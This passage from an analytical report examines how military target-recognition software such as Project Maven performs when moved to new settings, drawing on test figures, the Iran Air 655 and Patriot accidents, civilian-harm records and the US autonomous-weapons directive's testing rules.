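According to Simpson, an experimental program first received data from a sensor that was looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor, which was looking for several missiles from almost directly above. On the new data, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but estimated its own accuracy at 90%. Defense One says that the program performed well under the original conditions but doesn't give a percentage, so nobody can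 calculate the drop in accuracy from the public account.

The gap between confidence and accuracy is arguably worse than a drop in accuracy alone. If a program makes 100 identifications with 90% confidence in each, an operator would expect about 10 mistakes. At 25% accuracy, there are 75. Raising the decision threshold may not help. If the wrong identifications also have scores of around 0.90, most would pass a threshold of 0.85, the strictest in the earlier example with fighters and civilians.

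Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, told Defense One that programs become brittle when too many of their training images show the same viewpoint. Developers of driverless cars can film more streets, but an air force can't easily photograph an enemy's missiles from every side.

The test provides little evidence about civilians, because it involved missiles and the public account mentions no people. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody can say how much each change contributed to the result. Defense One does not give the number of test cases or explain whether "accurate" refers to the share of missiles found or the share of detections that were right. In a 2026 retelling, Air Force Times wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", whereas Defense One describes a test with a second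 set of sensor data.

### Project Maven's accuracy figures

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to use computer vision to find objects in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines many sources of intelligence and helps staff select targets. *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026), an excerpt from a book about the project, reports that every branch of the US military now uses the system.

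In the most quoted comparison, soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, or 30% in snow. York (2024), in the Kyiv Independent, credits these figures to Bloomberg. They appear to be recall rates, the share of tanks each identified correctly, so they don't measure how often Maven mistakes something else for a tank, which is the error that endangers civilians.

The comparison with soldiers is also incomplete, because York gives no separate figure for soldiers in snow to compare with the 30%. In 2026 Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The team also considered a direct comparison unfair, since software can search far more territory than people, who can then check what it finds. That is a reasonable argument for using Maven as a first filter over wide areas, but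 the filter's value then depends on how well people check the results.

Air Force Times also published these numbers in broader terms, with "objects" in place of "a tank" and "adverse conditions, such as bad weather or poor visibility" in place of snow. A reader could easily take them for a general measure that includes people.

Other figures from the project differ widely, partly because they measure different things:

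| Reported figure | Setting | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 80% accuracy on people, vehicles and types of building | A week into the first combat trials | Defense One, cited by Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* |
| More than half of detections wrong | Early use in Somalia | Manson's book, cited by Kraus |
| 30% accuracy or lower | The Philippines, after training on desert images | Manson, in The Wire China |
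| Detection scores of 10 to 30% | Ukraine, before retraining | Manson, in The Wire China |

The top two rows could both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. Suppose some footage shows 100 people and vehicles, and the software correctly identifies 80 of them but also mistakes 100 bushes and shadows for people or vehicles. It has found 80% of the real objects, but 100 of its 180 detections (56%) are wrong. The public accounts don't establish whether this happened, and the two figures may also come from different versions of the software.

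An interview with Manson in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, by Hendrix (2026), describes how the early errors affected the people who used the system in Somalia. The software judged each video frame separately, so its markings flickered on and off, and it marked far too much. The analysts soon stopped using it. After a specialist worked with them to adjust it, the software spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. The specialist's work also involved choices that accuracy figures don't measure, such as whether to mark a person with an outline or a solid marker, which could hide whatever he was carrying on his shoulder.

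The two lower rows are more relevant to moving a system to a new place. In the Philippines, the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, the algorithms failed to recognise tanks, could not tell whether a tank had lost its turret, and missed objects in snow. The team collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain the software. Scores then began to recover, but Manson doesn't say how far. Kraus reports that by May 2022 a US Army corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine with Maven's help, at one point 267 in a day. This shows that the system had become useful, but not how many of the suggested targets were correct.

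Nearly all of this comes from one reporter's interviews with people who worked on the project, so the different articles don't confirm one another. Kraus suggests that Manson may sometimes have received a curated view. But officials who wanted to promote Maven would have had little reason to invent such poor results. The accounts are decent evidence that recognition got much worse in new surroundings, but weak evidence of how much worse, and they contain almost no information about civilians.

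### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer accuracy figures for Maven don't seem to be public. The 60% figure dates from 2024 or earlier, so it is a poor guide to the current version, which may be much better. Since then, officials have mostly released information about speed. According to *Beyond Targeting*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Maven let a team of 20 do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. An official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and adding language models had raised it to 5,000.

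Faster targeting matters for civilians because it multiplies errors. At a hypothetical error rate of 1%, a force that hit 100 targets a day would make one mistake a day, and a force that hit 5,000 would make 50. To keep the number of mistakes constant, the error rate would have to be 50 times lower. Each target may also get less scrutiny. Kraus quotes an officer from Manson's book who described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

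Breaking Defense (2025) reports a similar trade-off in an Air Force trial, where planning software produced plans faster than people did but made subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The trial did not test recognition, but a plan with the wrong sensor could give recognition software a kind of image nobody has tested it on. Subtle errors are also harder for a reviewer to catch than absurd ones.

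Recent reports on target recognition aboard drones are discouraging but contain few numbers. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, an interview by Bateman and Manson (2026), Manson says that automatic target recognition has not been successful on the drones that the US is developing for a possible war over Taiwan. Maven's algorithms sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer after the military had collected many images of Chinese ships. But spray on a drone boat's lens could make the software lose track of a vessel, and the military struggled to install the algorithms on different manufacturers' drones.

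The Ukrainian manufacturer Ihor Matviyuk told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets in a contested environment because they are camouflaged. He expects it to work better in large offensives, where targets are in the open. His estimate is an impression rather than a measured result, and it concerns missed targets, not misidentified civilians. His company leaves the final decision to strike to an operator, which he says is meant to protect civilians.

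Manson's sources expect the US to accept more errors at sea than on land. In a war, the military might declare a section of the ocean hostile, give civilian ships time to leave, and treat whatever remained as the enemy. A miss would usually hit water. An algorithm that detects objects but can't identify them might be good enough under these conditions. It would be useless in a city, where most of what it detected would be civilians and their property, and a record of success at sea would not show that it could be used there.

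According to Manson, Maven's first chief, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, pushed the military to use minimally tested systems in wars, arguing that this was the only way to improve them and to teach soldiers to trust them. Experience in Ukraine partly supports his argument, since failures there led to new data and better scores. But people in a war zone have not agreed to take part in a trial, and developers can learn from a mistaken identification after a real strike only if somebody finds out who was there.

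## Accidents and strike records

After a weapon harms the wrong people in service, investigators can ask whether the setting differed from the one it was tested in, and whether that difference caused the harm. The best answers come from two air-defence accidents, in 1988 and 2003, because official investigators had access to crews or technical data. Neither weapon used machine learning to recognise targets, but both combined automatic tracking with human operators, as many newer systems do.

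### Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and military aircraft. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the ship hit the Airbus and killed all 290 people on board. The Vincennes carried Aegis, which combines a long-range radar with computers that track many aircraft at once and guide missiles to them.

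The crew of the USS Vincennes thought they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's accounts with the ship's data tapes for the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

| | Crew's account | Data tapes |
|---|---|---|
| Identification code | A military code linked to Iranian F-14s | Only a code of the type airliners use |
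| Altitude at launch | About 7,800 feet, descending | About 12,950 feet, climbing |
| Speed at launch | About 445 knots | About 385 knots |

The radar and its computers therefore had the right data. The crew misread it, partly because of how the equipment was designed.

The operator who read the military code had selected the Airbus on his screen as it took off. But the device that reads these codes covered only a limited area, which he had to move by hand, and that area stayed near the airport for almost 90 seconds while the Airbus flew on. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the code, because the atmosphere that day carried signals unusually far.

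The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. One operator kept calling out that the aircraft was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. Navy medical officers suggested that he expected an attack and unconsciously made the data fit. Fogarty also thought the operator might have read out the decreasing distance to the aircraft, and that others might have mistaken it for altitude. The large screens in front of the captain couldn't show altitude, so he relied on what people told him.

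The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. One gun had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots threw books and equipment off the desks. One officer noticed the aircraft climbing and called out that it might be a commercial flight. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge this.

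Senior officers disagreed about how much the misreadings mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and doubted the crew would have acted differently. If Crowe was right, the default label for unidentified aircraft mattered more than the wrong identification. Near a busy airport, such a default puts airliners at risk whenever a crew runs out of time to identify them.

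The setting made both problems worse. The Department of Defense investigation found that the Navy's tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft were "designed primarily for the open ocean environment". On the open ocean, a long-range radar gives a crew time to gather information, but off Bandar Abbas the radar first detected the Airbus at only 47 nautical miles. Eighteen commercial air routes crossed the Gulf and covered at least half of its navigable waters, and at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control centre in one week that July. Iranian military aircraft also sometimes used civilian codes and routes.

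The crew treated the lack of a reply to their radio warnings as a sign of hostile intent. According to Fogarty, the Airbus pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the distress frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. The crew also said in the warnings that the ship was in international waters, but ADST (2014), a US diplomatic history association, places it in Iranian territorial waters.

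### Earlier tests of Aegis

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, published *Weapons Testing* (1988) three weeks after the shootdown but had finished the research in March. *Weapons Testing* examined tests of six weapon systems, including tests of Aegis on cruisers of the same class as the Vincennes. For safety reasons, target drones could approach only from a predictable part of the test range. Crews also received advance notices that let them work out the general direction, timing and type of an attack. GAO concluded that the lack of stress had biased the results in favour of Aegis.

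Navy testers replied that advance warning to the crew did not matter, because Aegis could work without human intervention. On the Vincennes, people decided to fire, and the main error Fogarty identified was that they misread the data under stress.

Results from one test setting had also failed to carry over to another. The Navy simulated missile engagements at a land site in New Jersey, and the Pentagon's testing office told Congress that the results had an "excellent correlation" with those at sea. GAO compared the two sets of results and found the claim inaccurate for success in hitting targets.

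GAO's reviewers asked eleven questions about the realism of each test, such as whether a typical crew operated the system and whether the targets resembled enemy weapons. None was about airliners or other non-targets. Censors removed many passages from the published report, and what remains does not mention civil air traffic, so the public record doesn't show whether the Aegis tests included any. In *Weapons Testing*, testimony to Congress that September, Chelimsky (1988) said that performance estimates for the six systems tended to be "biased upward". This criticism also concerned how well the tests represented the enemy and the stress of combat.

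In an exercise in the Philippines in May 1988, the crew of the Vincennes practiced picking out attacking aircraft from many others, including normal traffic near an air base. But the ship deployed early and missed two exercises meant to prepare crews for the Middle East. Fogarty recommended that some drones in live missile exercises fly like airliners, with the correct codes, close to simulated hostile targets.

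The difference in setting probably contributed to the shootdown. It made the Airbus look ambiguous and left the crew little time, but the outcome also depended on the misreadings and the default assumption that the aircraft was hostile. An exercise that showed an airliner's flight profile to a crew already busy with gunboats could have exposed all of these problems.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

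Patriot is a ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles, and it had no assigned role against aircraft. But Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. Fox News describes a third incident, in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter and the pilot responded by bombing a radar.

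The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance and called its missile defence, the task it was built for, "a substantial success". The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths.

There were nine missiles and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, which the Board gives as a ratio of 4,000 to 1. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about 1 in 20,000. But because real targets were so rare, those shootdowns made up two of the eleven known engagements. A trial with 1,000 friendly flights and the same error rate would have had about a 95% chance of producing no shootdowns.

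The Board identified faults in the equipment, the software and the way crews worked, but cautioned that it often had too little data to determine exact causes. The table compares these faults with the errors on the Vincennes.

| Part of the system | Vincennes | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and identification signals | The radar tracked the Airbus correctly | The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly |
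| Software and displays | The main screens did not show altitude, and the code reader did not follow the selected aircraft | The system classified one aircraft as a radar-seeking missile and another as a ballistic missile |
| Crew and procedures | Operators misread the data, and the captain relied on their reports | Operators had learned to trust a largely automatic system and had little outside information |

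The setting seems to have mattered more here than on the Vincennes. The Defense Science Board considered a largely automatic protocol necessary against heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. Operators lose little by trusting the software when most of what a radar detects is hostile, but with 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, trusting it removes a check on its mistakes.

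The identification fault, by contrast, had already shown up in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. A more realistic test would probably have produced another warning that people ignored.

The two accidents call for opposite remedies. The Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control, while Fogarty thought that the captain of the Vincennes might not have fired if he had relied only on his computers. Whether adding a person makes a weapon safer therefore depends on whether the person or the computer is more likely to be wrong.

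### Civilians in air defence

Lewis, writing in 2018 for CNA, a US research organisation, suggests introducing autonomous weapons first where civilians are rare or easy to identify, such as in air defence. This example fits some airspace, since Fogarty found that airliners at high altitude were relatively easy to identify if they kept away from Iran. He proposed telling Iran that US ships would treat aircraft crossing its coast as non-threatening only if they flew above 25,000 feet.

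Airliners were not rare over the Gulf, however, and Iran Air 655 was low because it had just taken off. It was in its assigned corridor and sending the correct code, which is about as orderly as air traffic gets, so the case also counts against Ramos's idea that autonomous weapons may be suited to structured airspace. A defender of that idea could reply that the computers had the correct data and people misread them. An automatic system might have held its fire, but only if its rules treated an unidentified aircraft near an airport as a possible airliner. If its programmers had copied the crew's default of treating such an aircraft as hostile, it could have fired on the same data.

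The Patriot cases show that objects in the sky are not always easy to tell apart. They involved military aircraft, so they don't show how often the system would mistake an airliner for a missile. The category "air defence" is therefore too broad to establish that civilians are safe. Missile defence beside an international airport needs separate evidence from missile defence over a closed sea area.

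### A pedestrian outside a crossing

Designers can also fail to account for a common kind of civilian behaviour. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that its design did not allow for people crossing the road away from a crossing. The software changed its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. The safety driver had been looking at a phone.

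A test that placed pedestrians only at crossings would not have revealed this flaw. Lewis cites a study in which self-driving cars crashed five times as often as ordinary ones but were never at fault, because they obeyed the rules of the road but did not anticipate people who broke them. Civilians in a war zone also behave in ways that designers may not expect, such as driving towards a raid they don't know about.

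### Maven in Barisha and Somalia

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha, Syria. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the raid, Project Maven's software detected a vehicle carrying three Syrian men about 300 metres away, after people had missed it. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two of the men. The third, Barakat, lost an arm. He says they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

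The software correctly detected a vehicle, which would count as a success in a detection test. If Barakat's account is correct, the error was treating the men inside as a threat, and nothing in the public account suggests that Maven assessed who they were. Without the software, the men might have driven on unnoticed, so a system that finds more vehicles can lead to more civilian deaths if its users cannot tell who is inside.

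The same article, which The Intercept published with the monitoring group Airwars, compares civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the figures below, except deaths per strike, which are calculated from the others.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
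| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but there were so few strikes before Maven that a change of this size could easily be due to chance.

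A before-and-after comparison uses the earlier period to estimate what would have happened later without the software. This works only if nothing else important changed, but in Somalia the rules for strikes also changed. The Intercept (2020) reports that in March 2017 President Trump removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. According to Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate*, Amnesty International counted 34 strikes in the rest of that year, more than in the previous five years combined. The surge therefore began about eight months before Maven arrived.

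The rule change also falls inside the "before" period, so that period mixes strikes under the old and new rules. Comparing only the months after March 2017 would avoid this, but it would leave few strikes to analyse. Maven could also have increased the number of strikes by finding more targets, so the increase doesn't show that the software was not at fault.

A better design would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets. Researchers can't do this, because the Pentagon rarely reveals which strikes used the software. Bot Mutiny quotes The Intercept's conclusion that establishing AI's role in enough cases is "nigh impossible".

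Somalia is also a poor example of a system moving to an unfamiliar place because developers first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there, according to *Maven's dawn*, the version of Shabibi's (2026) article on Airwars' site. The claim in the subtitle is only that the analysis found no evidence that Maven reduced harm. The figures support this, but they don't show that Maven increased harm.

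### The school in Minab

In late February 2026, a missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, in south-eastern Iran, killed an estimated 120 children. US investigators considered American forces likely responsible. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that the US was then using AI on a large scale to choose targets. Anthropic's Claude model, working within the Maven Smart System, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. These facts alone do not show that software mistook the school for a military building.

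The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports findings that point instead to outdated records. The US had earlier classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry, and the military reportedly used seven-year-old images. The Decoder does not report that any software misread an image of the school, or say whether AI suggested this target.

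If this account is right, the label may have been correct when someone entered it and become wrong when the building's use changed. Recent images might have helped, since the analyst had noticed the changes, but better recognition of the old images would not have. Some targeting experts hope that automatic checks against public maps will catch such cases, but software that draws targets from an outdated database will repeat the database's errors faster than people would. A test of image recognition alone cannot detect outdated records, so testers also have to check how old the records are and whether corrections reach them.

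The Decoder adds that the US military has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, and that it is unclear whether anyone used it for the school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

### Human error in the same setting

A reasonable objection is that people misidentify civilians too, sometimes without any software. Lewis reports that about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In another, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter. Ramos, who authorised fire on fellow Rangers there, thinks software that combined sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he objects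 to letting a machine make the final decision.

These examples show that human judgement is an imperfect safeguard, but not that a machine would do better. Lewis's figure is a share of casualties, not an error rate, because it excludes the people whom soldiers looked at and correctly left alone.

People and software can be compared fairly only in the same setting. Suppose soldiers in a town mistake 4% of civilians for fighters (an invented figure). The invented detector from earlier had a pooled false positive rate of 0.3% in the field, which makes the soldiers look more than ten times worse. But in the town the detector mistakes 20% of civilians for targets, five times the soldiers' rate. Tired soldiers under fire, however, may do much worse than a machine.

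Small differences in circumstances can change people's judgement. The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and was not fighting gunboats. Its captain saw the same aircraft at the same time and judged it no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a pilgrimage flight and telling an officer, who did not remember hearing this. Testing only the crew of the Sides would have overstated human performance.

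The Patriot operators had learned to trust their software, so adding the separate error rates of the crew and the machine would not have predicted how they performed together. The people an autonomous system is compared with should also follow good procedures. Lewis describes how international forces in Afghanistan changed their planning from 2009, for example by studying normal civilian activity before an operation. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the missions.

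### Why strike records give no error rate

Strike records cannot replace the missing tests, because they don't show how many civilians a system assessed or how many it mislabelled. Suppose a system mislabels 20 civilians in a month, the military attacks ten of them, and investigators later identify four civilian deaths. The record would contain four deaths whether the system had assessed 10,000 civilians, an error rate of 0.2%, or 100,000, an error rate of 0.02%.

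Even the number of deaths is often in dispute. Airwars contrasts the two civilian deaths that the US conceded in Somalia in one annual report with the 14 that Amnesty found over 15 months. For Iraq and Syria, the US admitted 42 deaths, while local communities credibly reported more than 800. PRI (2019) reports that US Africa Command denied any civilian deaths in Somalia until April 2019, when it acknowledged two casualties from a strike a year earlier and blamed a reporting error.

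Official reporting on Somalia has since become more limited. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) counts 106 acknowledged US strikes there by early December and notes that the command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm in 2025. A later fall in officially recorded harm could simply reflect this change. Records elsewhere are sometimes better. For example, *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (Airwars, 2026) describes an official US report on two attacks in Yemen in 2025.

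Independent counts of civilian deaths depend on which strikes they include. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths over almost 19 years from declared or likely US actions. The lower figure is below the 104 deaths in the four years of the Maven comparison, presumably because that comparison also included strikes that were only alleged to be American.

The attacker's own labels can also hide errors. Experts told The Intercept that under looser targeting standards, the military may count more of the civilians it kills as combatants. If software wrongly labels a civilian as a fighter and the military records him as one after killing him, the error appears in the record as a correct identification.

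First official accounts can be badly wrong even when nobody doubts who died. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe at first described Iran Air 655 as diving and outside its usual corridor. Fogarty could correct this because Aegis had recorded the aircraft's position, altitude and codes second by second, and the buttons operators pressed. No comparable recordings seem to be public for any strike that involved Maven.

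## What the rules say about where a system must be tested

Neither the US directive on autonomous weapons nor the treaty law on weapons reviews explicitly requires a military to retest a weapon before moving it from open ground to a town. The directive comes close by requiring senior officials to approve a weapon again if its intended surroundings change enough. Treaty law requires states to review new weapons but leaves the testing up to each state. Road-vehicle rules tie approval more closely to the place of use, but they also have dangerous gaps.

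### Realistic environments and adaptive adversaries

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Department of Defense replaced it in January 2023. Both versions require rigorous checks of hardware and software, followed by realistic testing during development and under operational conditions.

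In the 2023 version, these measures must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic surroundings, against "adaptive adversaries" who use plausible countermeasures. The 2012 version required them to "ensure" it. The new wording is more realistic, since no finite number of tests can guarantee how a weapon will behave. It is also easier to satisfy, because the directive doesn't specify an error rate or level of confidence that would count as sufficient. A Pentagon under secretary is responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The section on testing still opens with the aim "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated.

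Whether a test environment is realistic depends on where the military intends to use the weapon. An empty desert range is realistic for a weapon meant for tank battles in an empty desert, and testers who put no civilians on it have followed the directive. The same range would be unrealistic for a weapon meant for towns. So the statement of intended use largely determines how much testers can learn about errors involving civilians.

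The directive's rules and glossary do not use the word "civilian". The nearest term is "non-targets". Before a weapon enters formal development, three senior officials must verify that its design and planned use account for risks to non-targets. The officials are not required to verify this again before fielding, when test results are available. They must then verify that testers assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, to a standard that fits the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, and that commanders can use it in line with the law of war.

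These checks should cover mistakes about civilians, because using force against the wrong people counts as an unintended engagement. But the directive doesn't require a separate error rate for civilians. A test report with a single pooled error rate of 0.3% could satisfy the wording even if the weapon labelled one civilian in five as a target.

The directive also limits what developers have to achieve. "Minimizing" failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, not reaching the lowest possible risk by never firing. This is reasonable, since a weapon that never engages anything is useless, but the definition does not specify what level is acceptable or whether that level should be lower where more civilians are present.

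### When a new setting counts as a change

Four provisions of the directive bear on retesting:

| What changes | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| The system itself, after its initial operational testing | Appropriate new testing, to make sure that critical safety features have not got worse |
| The algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those approved | A new senior review before formal development, and another before fielding |
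| The environment, while the weapon is in service | Monitoring, to identify when the weapon needs more testing |
| The use that a commander has in mind | Use consistent with the weapon's design, testing and approval |

Suppose the military has approved the drone from the earlier examples for use over an empty plain, and now plans to use it over a market town. The two environments differ substantially by any ordinary standard, so senior officials would have to approve the drone again. This provision requires a new review, not a new test. But the officials must verify that testers assessed the drone under realistic conditions, and they could hardly use results from the plain to verify that for a town.

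A military service could try to avoid the review by arguing that it had not changed the drone, but that argument seems weak to me. The rule does apply to "modified versions" or "variants" of an approved weapon, and this is the same machine with the same software. However, the text also lists the intended environment among the things that can take a weapon outside its approval.

The directive also requires commanders to use weapons in ways consistent with their testing and approval. Using a drone in a town would not meet this requirement if it had been tested only over a plain.

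The word "substantially" is harder to apply because the directive does not define it. The invented detector, for instance, mislabelled civilians at more than twice the rate in a village at harvest as in a town, because more people in the village carried long tools. An official comparing written descriptions might class both places as "populated rural area" and see no substantial difference. To recognise the difference, the official would need to know that long tools raise the error rate, which requires having already tested the detector on people who carry them.

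Monitoring could catch some of these cases. Before fielding, the senior officials must verify that a regime is in place to monitor changes in the environment, the data inputs and the use of the weapon. A new camera or persistent haze would show up in the images. Mislabelled civilians are harder to spot, since strike records rarely show how many people a system assessed or how many it mislabelled.

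The directive is stricter about software updates than about changes of place. A developer who changes the software after initial operational testing has to test it again, however small the change. A unit that moves unchanged software from a plain to a town first has to judge whether the two places differ substantially, although the move may affect the town's civilians far more than an update would.

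Testers must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data, as Maven's developers retrained theirs in Ukraine. But reprogramming helps only after someone has noticed the errors, and if the weapon attacks people, those errors may already have killed someone.

Outsiders can't check how officials apply these rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson would not discuss the review of any particular weapon.

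### Weapons and software outside the review

Several kinds of weapon do not need the senior review. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment, not people. Aegis on the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries in Iraq would probably have qualified in at least some uses. Yet the aircraft they shot down had people on board, and the weapons' crews had trouble with crowded airspace. The exemption is based on the assumption that a weapon aimed at equipment is less dangerous to people, which is a poor assumption near an airport.

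Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt too. If an operator approves each target that a drone's software suggests, the drone can move from the plain to the town without a new senior review. The general testing rules still apply to it, including the duty to monitor for changes in the environment. The protection the operator adds depends on how well she can catch the software's mistakes in the town, which a test on the plain does not measure.

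The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the separate section on testing, so testing still appears to be required when the review is waived. Congress included a section on notification of waivers in the defence law for fiscal 2026 (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

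The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to software that is not part of a weapon system. A targeting aid such as Maven can therefore suggest targets in a new country without triggering any of the provisions in the table, even though the software makes the same recognition errors in a headquarters as it would on a drone. CSIS argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. That would extend the directive to some of what it now leaves out.

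### The Pentagon's guidebook on testing

In September 2025, the Department of Defense published more detailed advice in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). It is mainly for government teams who test systems during development, before operational trials. The guidebook is not binding, and its scope section states that it "is not a directive".

The guidebook is more direct than the directive about whether test results carry over to new settings. It lists among the main problems that opaque software or AI components "lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios". On this view, if a drone has never flown over a market, its error rate there is unknown, however well it performed over open terrain.

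The guidebook also notes a problem that arises before testing, which is that requirements for autonomous systems are often too broad, too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent or impossible to test. For example, a tester working from a requirement to "identify military vehicles in all terrain" has no reason to choose a market over a gravel pit. If the requirement names towns, dusk and armed guards, she knows what to put in the test set.

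It also observes that when nobody controls a system continuously, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designers, developers and testers. An operator who sees children beside a truck can hold fire, but if the weapon can fire without an operator's decision, the testers need to have anticipated that children might be there.

The guidebook's recommended methods include adversarial testing, in which testers look for ways to make the system fail, and assurance cases, which are structured arguments that tie each safety claim to its evidence. An assurance case would require a developer to write down the claim that results from open terrain also hold in towns, so a reviewer could ask for the evidence. The guidebook also recommends certifying systems for particular tasks and continuing to test them after the military has accepted them. Both practices fit the view that approval should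 cover only stated conditions.

Like the directive, the guidebook excludes decision aids that do not act physically. It covers AI inside autonomous systems, whether that AI relies on machine learning or on complex programmed rules.

### The 2026 revision and the Senate's draft

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a September 3 deadline for updating the directive and requires a review every year after that. The update does not seem to be public yet, so there is no sign that the wording on retesting has changed.

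The memorandum requires AI for national security to be robust, which it defines as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". If the revised directive adopted that definition, testers would have to try weapons outside the settings developers designed them for. But the memorandum also calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and an impatient official might consider a new review for each new setting one of them.

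It also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, and a plan for computing facilities that should include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. White House officials will review the methods before publication "where appropriate", so some may remain secret.

Officials disagree about how much the revision matters. Michael Horowitz, who led the directive's 2022 update, told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that he was not very concerned, because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability. Senator Ruben Gallego feared that the Pentagon would move too fast and wrote to the defense secretary for more information. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop. The directive's text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and allows fully autonomous weapons, so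 it does not require an operator in the loop.

Congress may put some of the testing rules into law. On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence policy bill for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing review process into law and set testing criteria. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that weapons function as anticipated in realistic environments against adaptive adversaries. This restores "ensure", the stronger verb used in 2012, although a finite number of tests still could not be conclusive.

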